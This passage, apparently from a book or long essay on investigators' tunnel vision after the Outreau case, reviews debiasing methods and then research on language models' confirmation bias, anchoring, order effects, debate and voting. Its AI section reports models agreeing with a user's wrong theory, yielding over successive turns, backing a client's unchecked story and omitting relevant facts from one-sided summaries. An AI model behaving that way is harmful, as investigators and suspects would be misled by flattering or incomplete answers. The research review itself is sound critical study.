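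The experiments also differ from real investigations, because participants spend only a few minutes reading two pages about an invented assault, and nobody goes to prison as a result. Investigators have more time to reflect and colleagues to correct them, which might reduce bias. But they also have months of work to defend, a superior waiting for an arrest, and suspects already in custody, which might increase it. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger, so their percentages do not apply to real cases.

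A search of the literature up to January 2020 found thirty studies of how people weigh the evidence in a criminal case as a whole. Eighteen tested police, judges or other professionals, or used real police records. Two of those came from the United States and the rest from Austria, Britain, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. None tested French investigating judges, such as the one who led the Outreau investigation.

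## Methods for reducing investigators' bias and how well they work

Researchers have documented investigators' bias far more often than they have tried to reduce it. Meterko, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Criminal Investigations, Cognitive Bias, and Wrongful Convictions*, counted 97 papers with original data on bias in criminal justice and only six that tested a remedy. Some remedies aim to change how investigators reason, while others limit what investigators know or bring in someone else to decide or object.

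### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) asked American students who supported or opposed the death penalty to read about two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. Students given no special instructions found more fault with the study that contradicted their view. Telling students to be objective and unbiased made no noticeable difference. Other students were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been the opposite, and this largely removed the double standard.

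The French rule that judges must investigate "à charge et à décharge" (for and against the suspect) is closer to the instruction that failed, because it requires judges to be even-handed without specifying how. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, suggest why the more specific instruction might work. People readily find reasons for what they already believe, but they can also find reasons against it if someone requires them to.

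Barbara O'Brien (2009) tested two such requirements with students who read a mock police file. According to *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a blog post about her early experiments, the first half of the file pointed to an obvious suspect and the second half to a stronger one. Nearly everyone who had to name a suspect halfway through chose the obvious one, and they still tended to suspect him at the end. O'Brien then asked some students to write down why their suspect might be innocent. They showed no more bias than students who had never named anyone. Students who instead had to name two more suspects remained as biased as those who had named only one.

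Naming more suspects probably failed to reduce bias because it left the evidence against the first suspect unexamined. The Outreau accusers named dozens of adults, but having more names did not help establish whether the accusations were true.

Professionals may also ignore an alternative scenario they know about. *Blindness to alternative scenarios in evidence evaluation* (Rassin, 2010) found that police officers, prosecutors and judges rated the evidence as about equally incriminating whether or not they knew of another suspect. In *Reducing tunnel vision with a pen‐and‐paper tool* (2018), Rassin therefore asked some participants to score how well each piece of evidence fitted the suspect's guilt and how well it fitted an alternative scenario. Scoring seemed to reduce tunnel vision, whereas just reading the alternative did not. The two scores amount to a rough likelihood ratio, so they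 would show that evidence such as the treasurer's sweating is nearly worthless.

Not every version of this exercise works. In another experiment, mock jurors had to play devil's advocate while considering each piece of evidence, and their reading of the evidence still shifted towards the verdict they favoured.

### Having to give reasons

Making people explain their reasoning can also change it. O'Brien (2009), in *Recipe for Bias*, reviewed research on accountability and found that people weigh evidence more evenly if they know beforehand that they will have to justify their method to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. If they learn this only after committing themselves, they look for arguments to defend their choice. Having to answer for the result rather than the method has a similar effect. O'Brien argued that prosecutors are badly placed in this respect because, once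 they have charged someone, success means persuading a court.

Her own experiments only partly supported this. Making students accountable for their method instead of the outcome had no effect on bias, but expecting to have to persuade someone made it worse.

*Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt* (Maegherman, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants decided a murder case and explained their verdicts in writing, under rules modelled on those for judges in different legal systems. The German rules require judges to discuss facts that support a version of events they rejected, while the Dutch rules require less. Participants following the German rules mentioned more exonerating evidence than those following the Dutch rules, but convicted about as often.

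Since 2007, French investigating judges have had to set out the evidence on both sides in their closing orders. The experiment suggests that this requirement may change what judges write more than what they decide. It could still help an appeal court by showing it the contrary evidence.

Training, which is already common in Canada, can reduce bias for a while. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, cite an experiment in which people played a video game that measured their confirmation bias and gave them feedback. They were still less biased two months after a single session. But as Maegherman points out, the effects of training generally fade, and people recognise bias in their colleagues more readily than in themselves.

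### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses for intelligence analysts, and some police forces have adopted it. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst drops evidence that fits every explanation equally well. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first, however much evidence supports the others.

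The invented theft from the sports club shows how this works:

| Evidence | The treasurer did it | Another key-holder did it | A burglar without a key did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone opened the door with a key | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| The treasurer sweated when questioned | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The treasurer deposited 4,000 euros the next morning | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
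| A restaurant bill places the treasurer 40 kilometres away | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| **Items against** | **1** | **1** | **2** |

The table removes the sweating from the evidence and ranks the burglar last. It also shows that the investigator should check the deposit and the restaurant bill next. In *Thinking in Columns, Not Tunnels*, Houck recommends the method to forensic scientists partly because it lets others challenge their reasoning.

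But the treasurer and the other key-holders are tied, although the two items that separate them differ greatly in strength. An innocent treasurer might happen to deposit 4,000 euros, but if the bill is his and the time is right, it clears him, because he could not have been in two places at once. The method also has no clear rule for when an unlikely event becomes an "inconsistent" one, and it does not account for how likely each explanation was at the start.

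Dhami and colleagues tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, randomly assigning half of them to a half-day of training in it. The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve facts about the man, and how common each fact was in each tribe. By Bayes' theorem, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46 percent.

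Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose that tribe (36 percent), as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33 percent). With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 27 percentage points, so the trial cannot rule out a sizeable benefit or a sizeable harm. More worryingly, 20 of the 25 trained analysts left at least two tribes tied, compared with three of the 16 untrained analysts whose rankings could be checked. Only three trained analysts used the population figures, compared with 13 untrained ones. Nine trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own table.

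The trial may not have been a fair test of the method, because only five of the trained analysts followed its central rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation. It is also weak evidence on whether a table is better than none, since 14 of the untrained analysts drew much the same table without being told to. But detectives would probably find the rules even harder to follow in a real investigation, because the trained analysts had just learned the method, had all the information they needed and knew that it was accurate.

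Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, found signs that the method had made the probabilities the analysts gave afterwards less accurate and less coherent. Because these were the same analysts, this does not count as a second, independent failure.

In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021) gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them ask six questions from a list of 24. Half the questions could incriminate the suspect and half could clear him. Some students learned to analyse competing hypotheses, and the others received general information about bias. Both groups preferred questions that could clear the suspect, so the experiment could not show whether the method reduces bias towards guilt.

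The layout of Heuer's table may also be a poor choice. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested 161 students and staff at a British university. Putting the explanations in rows and the evidence in columns reduced confirmation bias, but Heuer's layout, which is the reverse, did no better than plain text. In a second study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts showed no confirmation bias, so it is unclear how much they needed the method.

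Structured methods may still be worth developing. In a simulated investigation, 75 trainee investigators reached better conclusions with a different, software-supported method, although its developers also ran the test.

### Keeping irrelevant information from examiners

A laboratory can prevent some errors by not giving examiners information they do not need. *The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) discusses the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. Itiel Dror and two colleagues used that error in an experiment with five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each examiner received a pair of prints that they had declared a match years earlier, but was told that it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer called it a match.

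Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) ran a similar study with a DNA mixture from a real American rape case. Two analysts who knew about the case had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the data to 17 other analysts without telling them about the case. One agreed, four found the data inconclusive and twelve excluded the suspect. Analysts were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, so differences in laboratory practice may explain part of the disagreement. But the result shows that analysts can interpret the same DNA mixture very differently.

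Telling a forensic examiner about the other evidence in a case is dangerous because a court may then count that evidence twice. Suppose a suspect's confession raises the odds of guilt from 1:4 to 1:1. An examiner who knows about the confession then declares an unclear fingerprint a match, which would normally multiply the odds by ten. The court arrives at odds of 10:1, or a 91 percent probability of guilt. But if the examiner would have called any such print a match after hearing about the confession, the match adds no information and the probability should stay at 50 percent.

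Sequential unmasking, which Dan Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA in 2008, controls the order in which examiners receive information. Examiners study the trace from the crime scene and write down what they see before they receive the suspect's sample. This stops them from reading the sample's features into an unclear trace. A later version, linear sequential unmasking, extends the idea to other kinds of evidence and requires examiners to record any change to their first analysis.

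In a guest post for CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, researchers from the Innocence Project also recommended using several comparison samples and hiding earlier examiners' results. The additional samples serve the same purpose as photographs of uninvolved people in a police album. The first Outreau albums had no such photographs.

Withholding information to reduce bias suits experts with a narrow task. The Outreau psychologists, for example, could have assessed a child without knowing who else had accused the same adult. The method is harder to apply to a lead investigator, who has to know most of the case to decide what to do next. Someone else would have to withhold the information, but a French investigating judge works alone.

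### Bringing in someone new

People who have made a decision often defend it, so one remedy is to give the next decision to somebody else. Barry Staw (1976) asked business students to divide 20 million dollars between two parts of a company. Students who had earlier chosen to invest in one part, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it about 13 million. Students who learned that somebody else had made the same bad choice gave it about 9 million.

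The experiment with Swedish judges who had ordered detention also suggests that changing the decision-maker may help, and the Canadian prosecutors' guidelines already recommend a change of prosecutor in some cases. But a newcomer can adopt the predecessor's theory when taking over the file, as Cyril Lacombe did at Outreau.

Someone new to a case should read the evidence before the previous investigator's conclusions. A checklist may also help. In a 2008 British experiment, investigators who used a review tool produced better reviews of a closed murder case than those who did not. The researchers noted that the tool might have worked only by slowing people down.

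### Appointed and genuine dissenters

The Canadian prosecutors wanted a devil's advocate to review major cases. The idea assumes that an objection is just as useful when the objector has been told to make it. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues tested this in a 2001 study of groups discussing a legal dispute. They compared members who really disagreed with the majority to three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group did not know, one known to agree with the assigned position, and one known to disagree with it.

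Genuine disagreement led the other group members to think of more and better ideas than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate did. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate prompted people to come up with more arguments for their original view. Perhaps they felt they had dealt with the opposing case by listening to it.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) studied how groups choose information, a task closer to an investigator's work. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three to make a business decision. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, while in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups that agreed from the start tended to request information supporting their choice. Genuine disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did, partly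 because it made the groups less confident.

Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to make a hiring decision. Each member had only part of the information, so the group had to pool what its members knew to find the best candidate. Groups that initially agreed on the wrong candidate almost never found the best one, while those that initially disagreed did better, even when every member had started with a wrong choice.

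Part of the advantage of genuine dissent may be that it carries information. A devil's advocate objects to sound and unsound cases alike:

likelihood ratio = P(objects | case unsound) / P(objects | case sound) = 1/1 = 1

When someone is assigned to object to every case, the objection itself gives colleagues no reason to change their minds, although an argument or a fact in it might. Suppose instead that a colleague who is free to agree objects to 40 percent of unsound cases and 10 percent of sound ones. An objection from this colleague is four times as likely when a case is unsound, so the team should worry about the case even before hearing the reasons.

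To find sincere disagreement, which cannot be ordered, a police chief can ask several officers to write down their views separately before they meet, then make sure that anyone who disagrees is heard. At Outreau, Maurice Marlière and François-Xavier Masson already had real doubts, so a procedure that made Burgaud answer those doubts was more necessary than a devil's advocate. Devil's advocates are more useful when everyone agrees, particularly if they can order a check, such as the 100-dollar test on the twine in the Sophonow case.

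### Organised contradiction in the Netherlands

In June 2000, a man attacked two children in a park in Schiedam, near Rotterdam, and killed one of them. The police suspected a passer-by who had called for help. According to In-Mind's *From Pervasive Beliefs To Wrongful Convictions*, he came to their attention after soliciting a minor. He confessed, then withdrew the confession, and the police went on questioning him for four months. The surviving child's description did not fit him, and DNA from the crime scene was not his, but the courts convicted him. In 2004 another man confessed, and DNA supported his account. Some officers still believe the passer-by was guilty.

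The case led to a reform of Dutch criminal investigation. In 2006 the police introduced "tegenspraak" (contradiction), in which officers from outside the team review an investigation and question its assumptions. Renze Salet and Jan Terpstra examined 26 such reviews and interviewed police officers for *Tegenspraak bij de politie* (2013). They found that reviewers struggled to decide how closely to work with the team. Close contact gives reviewers knowledge and trust that they may need to persuade the detectives, but they may lose their independence and start to share the detectives' theory.

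Some reviewers acted as devil's advocates, while others supervised the team or concentrated on procedure. Some would rather have been investigating cases themselves, and many did not want to fall out with colleagues. Their reviews led to specific but usually small changes in investigations, and Salet and Terpstra found no evidence that any case had changed course radically. They still recommended keeping the system, although it used scarce staff.

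Jelle Groenendaal and Ira Helsloot got similar answers when they interviewed Dutch investigators about the wider reform. The investigators said that the devil's advocates generally gave sound advice but did not fundamentally change investigations, and that the reform mainly made people more aware of tunnel vision. They could not say whether it had produced more correct convictions or prevented wrongful ones.

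Researchers have studied organised contradiction in real investigations more thoroughly than any other remedy described here. The experiments on reasoning, competing hypotheses and dissent used invented problems. The experiments with fingerprints, DNA and the closed murder file used real material, but nobody's liberty depended on the answers.

Small changes were probably all that Salet and Terpstra could have expected to see, because most investigations do not need rescuing. If one serious investigation in a hundred is heading for a wrongful conviction, the chance that a sample of 26 contains at least one is:

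1 − 0.99²⁶ ≈ 0.23

Those 26 cases most likely included no wrongful convictions, so even a perfect system of contradiction would have had none to prevent. A better test would randomly assign reviewers to some of several hundred investigations and count intermediate results, such as how many alibis the police checked and how many other suspects they seriously considered.

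## Confirmation bias, anchoring and order effects in language models

Most remedies for tunnel vision take up staff time, so police forces have a reason to want a computer to read the file too. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then to follow instructions. Someone can give it a case file, ask whom the evidence points to and get a fluent answer within minutes. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) examines the risks of using such models in British policing, for example to fill in risk assessments of offenders. One risk is that a model repeats victim-blaming language from officers' statements.

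Researchers define a language model's biases by what it writes, because it has no beliefs in the human sense. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines confirmation bias in a model as tending to amplify whatever a question takes for granted, even when that is false. If a user asks why it is harmful to eat watermelon seeds, such a model would explain a harm that does not exist. A detective who asks how the treasurer got into the clubhouse has likewise assumed that he was there. But besides answering questions, a model that helped run an investigation would have to revise its conclusions as evidence arrived and choose what to check.

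### Choosing what to test

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eight language models a version of Wason's number task. They ran three of the models both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Each of the resulting eleven set-ups played 80 games. A game began with three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. The model guessed the rule, proposed three more numbers, was told whether they fitted, and guessed again, for 45 turns.

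Suppose the game starts with 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even. A model that guesses "the last two numbers are equal" may test 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6. Both fit its guess, so it has made the same mistake as most of Wason's students. Testing 2, 4, 6 would refute the guess, because that triple follows the hidden rule although its last two numbers differ.

Jhaveri and colleagues measured bias by dividing the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that agreed with it. Among Wason's students, this ratio averaged 1.79 for those who got the rule right at their first announcement and 0.24 for the rest. Without special instructions, all eleven model set-ups scored below one, from 0.14 to 0.72. The share of games in which a set-up found the rule ranged from 6 percent (Qwen3-8B without reasoning) to 73 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

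The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. With "think in opposites", the model had to pick a feature of the last example and test numbers with the opposite feature. With "dual goal", it had to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that do not. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such instructions raised average success from 42 to 56 percent, but this average covers only the six set-ups with reasoning. In the other five, success started at 19 percent, and thinking in opposites raised it to 25 percent while the dual goal lowered it to 13.

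Longer reasoning did not reduce the bias by itself. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41 percent of games, up from 33 percent, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. It apparently drew better conclusions from its tests without choosing better tests.

The success rates overstate how well the models would do as investigators, because a game counted as solved if any one of the guesses was right. A detective who worked that way might arrest several innocent people before finding the culprit. Most of the hidden rules were also broad. As Klayman and Ha pointed out about the original task, broad rules make tests that fit the current guess unusually uninformative.

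Some of the benefit lasted without the instruction to think in opposites. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers it had given under that instruction. With up to five retries, the retrained model solved 60 percent of a set of hard competition mathematics problems, compared with 33 percent for the original. The same training gave the larger Qwen3-32B a gain too small to distinguish from chance. In both cases the researchers told the model whenever its answer was wrong, feedback an investigator rarely gets.

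### Evidence against an earlier answer

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested how models revise a conclusion when new facts arrive. A model might read that atools normally have some property and that a certain object is an atool, and later learn that the object is an exception. The nonsense words kept the model from relying on remembered facts. After each new fact, it had to answer yes, no or unknown to whether the conclusion still held.

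Sadhu and colleagues tested whether models that had just answered "yes" were less accurate when the next fact defeated that answer than when it supported it. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without a reasoning mode, on two kinds of reasoning. Confirmation bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap. When reasoning from general rules with exceptions, it answered correctly for only 3.5 percent of the facts that defeated its "yes", 94 percentage points less than for supporting facts. When reasoning about categories and subcategories, its gap was 25 points.

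Models often identified the contrary evidence but didn't change their answer. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 percent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but was right about the conclusion itself only 20 percent of the time. A model like this might label the neighbour's retraction as weakening the case against the treasurer and still recommend charging him.

Part of the gap may come from a general tendency to answer "yes". A supporting fact always made "yes" the right answer, so a model with that tendency would look biased even if its earlier answer had no influence on it. Sadhu and colleagues did not give the task to people, so nobody knows whether a human reader would have done better.

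With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B's gap on the rules task fell from 67 points to less than one. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering but had a gap of 67 points on the same task, so the benefit depends on the model. For Qwen3-32B it also depended on the task, since the reasoning mode nearly removed its resistance to contrary facts in the rules task but did not make it look for such facts in the number task.

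A model can also settle on an answer before it reasons. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) that had to choose between walking and driving. Driving was right, but the model chose walking in 194 of the 204 runs in which it gave a definite answer. Extended reasoning corrected very few runs, and an answer format with compulsory headings made the model wrong every time. This was one model on what seems to have been a single puzzle, but police forms also have compulsory headings, and their designers could easily put the conclusion too near the top.

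Early mistakes matter more in a long conversation, because the model rereads its own answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) builds on work by Laban and colleagues, who found that 15 models did much worse on school mathematics problems when the details came a few at a time instead of all at once. Deleting the model's earlier answers restored part of the lost accuracy. Some models had invented a detail early and then relied on it. Evidence in an investigation also arrives a few items at a time, so it may be safer to give the model the whole file again after each new item, without its previous conclusions.

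### Agreement with the person asking

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions and added a user's opinion, right or wrong, in 21 wordings. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28 percent. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert cut accuracy by 16 points. Users' claims to be experts themselves made almost no difference. Larger models resisted wrong opinions better but were no better at correcting their own errors.

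Detectives who share a theory are likely to write "we". The experiment used questions with short answers that a model either knew or did not, so the percentages do not apply to a file full of evidence. Following a user's opinion can be sensible when users are usually right, and correct opinions did raise the models' accuracy. But if a model would agree with the detective's theory whether or not it was right, its agreement supports the theory no more than Badaoui's confirmation supported the claim that the invented murder had happened.

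In legal work this agreement can be harder to notice. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in simulated legal consultations, found that they could adopt a client's version of events without checking it and then build professional-looking legal support for it. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) describes the related risk that a model summarising a case for one side will leave out relevant facts. A prosecutor who asks for a summary could thus get one that omits relevant facts but contains no false statements.

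*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions and found that they became more likely to adopt a wrong suggestion over successive turns. David Delplanque similarly changed his answers when Burgaud kept asking.

Telling a model not to agree with the user does not reliably prevent sycophancy. In *SWAY* (2026), the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" had no effect on some models and made others more sycophantic. Having the models work through the question under both possible assumptions nearly eliminated sycophancy in most of them. Lord, Lepper and Preston had found the same pattern in students.

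### Sentences and verdicts

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested anchoring in sentencing with Jev, a specialised model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev was repeatedly given the same shoplifting case, preceded by a line stating the sum of two dice, and each time chose a prison term from a scale of three to nine months. A sum of 9 instead of 3 lengthened its average sentence by 0.30 months, from 6.25 to 6.55. In the 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues that inspired the test, the same two numbers changed people's sentences by 2.53 months.

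That is a much smaller effect, but Jev may have done well partly because the experiment is famous. It solved a well-known probability puzzle in all 500 attempts but got a reworded version wrong every time in another 500. Imperatrice and colleagues did not reword the dice test. In an older comparison, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's answers moved by 45 percent of the difference between two anchors, and people's moved by 61 percent.

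Reviewers usually see an earlier assessment, so it may be a more dangerous anchor than dice. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers asked eight models to grade work and sometimes showed them a previous score. Seeing the score shifted the grades of seven models, and none of the instructions the researchers tried worked well enough to recommend for general use. As with human reviewers, the simplest precaution is to hide the earlier decision until the model has read the evidence.

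Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied verdicts directly. Models learn about criminal cases largely from written judgments, whose statements of fact are usually there to justify a conviction. Jeong and Lee had small models from 2024 decide criminal cases, including Chinese ones in which other researchers had rewritten the facts to make the defendant innocent. They compared several ways of asking for a verdict. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict:

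| How the model reached its verdict | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 30% | 30% | 1.0 |
| After listing the facts under set headings | 78% | 56% | 1.4 |
| After three legal steps | 22% | 18% | 1.2 |
| Headings and legal steps together | 96% | 53% | 1.8 |

When asked directly, the model mostly acquitted, and its verdicts were useless as evidence. The most structured method was the most informative, but it convicted more than half of the innocent people. A court that cares more about avoiding wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals might reasonably choose neither method.

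Real acquittals were even harder for language models to judge correctly. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 judgments from South Korean courts and tested a model that other researchers had trained on rewritten cases. It gave guilty verdicts for 83 percent of the innocent defendants. Jeong and Lee think it had learned to recognise artificial signs of innocence that real judgments lack. Its training on Chinese cases may also have prepared it badly for Korean ones.

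In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models played jurors who learned about the case and then heard the defendant's statement. The statement did not change their decision in roughly 70 to 80 percent of cases. This need not be bias, since an expression of regret may contain no evidence. But one juror, played by GPT-4o mini, changed from not guilty to guilty after hearing such a statement, apparently in a negative reaction to the defendant's manner and privileged position.

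### The order of the evidence

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked three models from 2024 to choose between pairs of texts, then swapped the order within each pair. The swap changed the choice in 30 percent of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 66 percent for Qwen2.5 72B. Instructions meant to reduce bias barely reduced this order effect and slightly worsened errors such as anchoring. Adjusting the internal signals of the two open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, cut biased answers by 26 to 32 percent but sometimes badly damaged Qwen's other abilities.

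Weighing a file is harder than choosing between two texts, and models also combine evidence inconsistently. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compared a model's response to two opposing findings together with its responses to each alone. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the combined response differed from what the separate responses implied by 7.54 decibans, a logarithmic unit for odds. This is a factor of about 5.7, enough to move a probability from 50 to 85 percent. Further training reduced the error. *Elicitation Matters* (2026), which used numerical data, found that a language model could reach different final estimates depending on the order of the data, whereas a standard statistical method reached the same estimate in any order.

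### Advantages over a human investigator

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may favour answers that agree with their own views. This can create a pressure similar to that on an investigator whose career depends on defending an earlier decision. Models do not get tired, however, unlike the detention judges in Boulogne who were still deciding cases at one in the morning.

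*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapted a detective board game that reveals evidence bit by bit to test language models. Over nine months of 2025, the models' results rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5 percent. About half the gain came with the arrival of reasoning models. Performance still fell on longer cases, and the longest had only about 4,000 words, while the Outreau file ran to thousands of pages.

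More capable models do not necessarily revise their estimates enough. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem, but that every model tested changed them too little. GPT-5.1 had the largest bias in the DERELAB experiments, although it was one of the newest models tested. The strongest model in the number task was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released far more capable models, and these results may not hold for them.

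A model's most useful advantage is that it can reread a file with no memory of the first reading. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* warns that magistrates who rule an item inadmissible have already read it and may be influenced by it. With a model, someone can delete the item from the file and start again.

### A shuffled-order test

An investigator can also measure an order effect in a single case by rerunning a model. Suppose the file on the treasurer has ten items, including the neighbour's sighting and the restaurant bill that places him 40 kilometres away. Ten items can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so the investigator has to test only a sample of them.

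The investigator first gives the model the file in its original order 200 times and asks whether the evidence justifies a charge. The repeats show how much the answer varies by chance. Each run needs a new conversation, because earlier judgments can affect later ones. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment by Temkit that found this effect across 12 models, with the strongest effect on uncertain items. Suppose the model answers "yes" 194 times, or 97 percent.

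The investigator then runs the model on 200 random orders, and this time it answers "yes" 124 times, or 62 percent. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.07

Chance cannot explain a fall of 35 points, so much of the model's apparent certainty came from the order of the file.

To find out which items are responsible, the investigator can sort the shuffled runs by the order of two items. Suppose the model answers "yes" in 82 of the 100 runs where the sighting comes before the bill, but in only 42 of the 100 where the bill comes first. The difference is 40 points, with a margin of error of about 12. The investigator then has good reason to check both items before doing anything else, starting with a call to the restaurant.

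The 62 percent figure is the share of orders in which the model would charge the treasurer, not the probability that he is guilty. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) recommends averaging a model's answers over several orders. In the paper's experiment, averaging over different orders of the worked examples in a general-knowledge test slightly improved the model's probabilities, but its accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points, which could have been chance.

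Shuffled evidence must keep its dates, because the order in which it came to light can be evidence. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) discusses a defendant who says that the killer was Samoan, and a DNA expert whose findings support this. The defendant's story is much more convincing if he told it before he knew of the findings. In the Outreau file, only the dates showed that a foster carer had listed Legrand's name before Badaoui gave it.

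A stable answer can also be wrong. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found that signs that a model had settled on an answer did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Repetition in the case file is a particular danger, because paraphrases of one piece of evidence can outweigh distinct evidence, according to a finding by Naphade cited in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026). If a model counts Badaoui's accusation and two echoes of it as three witnesses, it may do so whatever order the evidence is presented in, and 200 matching verdicts would then be no stronger evidence than one.

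## Whether AI systems that argue among themselves can replace an opponent

Running one model 200 times cannot reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Developers therefore often have one or more models argue about an answer before anyone relies on it. If that worked well enough, an AI investigator might not need an opponent, and a suspect without an active lawyer would have less to fear.

### Ways to make models argue

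The design that needs the least computing uses one model, which answers a question, is told to look for faults in its answer, and then revises it. In a debate, several copies of a model answer the same question separately, read each other's answers and answer again. After a few rounds, a majority vote usually decides the final answer. Developers can also run the debate with models from different companies.

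In a judged debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes consultancy as a single model arguing for an answer and responding to a weaker judge's questions. The appeal judges in Douai were in a similar position to the judge in consultancy, since they had one investigator's file and little time to question it.

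AI systems get inconsistent results when they criticize their own work. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), one method of self-review changed DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by −0.6 to +19.8 percentage points across six tests, while another lowered it on all six, by up to 25 points. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the author's blind spots, and that internal feedback cannot identify information the model never had.

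*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* tries to get the benefit of debate from one model, without any exchange of arguments. The method compares the model's internal signals for pairs of questions that differ only in slant, such as a request for evidence that a food additive is harmful and a request for evidence that it is not. The average difference gives a direction in which slant shifts the signals. The method then shifts the signals along that direction by seven different amounts, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and blends the resulting predictions, with weights that depend on the question's slant.

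On a test built around common misconceptions, Mistral 7B answered 30 percent of the questions correctly in all three wordings, one neutral and two slanted. The method raised this to 59 percent, while a debate among four copies of the model lowered it to 12 percent. On neutral yes-or-no questions, however, debate raised the same model's score from 62 to 73 percent. The method corrects for slant in the question, but much of the slant in the Outreau file was in the recorded answers.

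### Debate against a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the benefit of debating from the benefit of having several answers. They gave five copies of a small model seven tests, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine, and averaged the results:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
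| Five copies, two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five copies, five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

A plain vote beat debate for both models, and longer debates did worse. With a larger model, voting and the better forms of debate scored about the same on two of the tests. Giving the copies different professional roles helped slightly on medical questions, where the best debate scored 84 percent and the vote scored 82 percent.

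Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each copy moves towards the answers it reads, and right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. The copies' average belief in the right answer then stays, in expectation, where it started. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and each of five copies has a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that at least three are right is:

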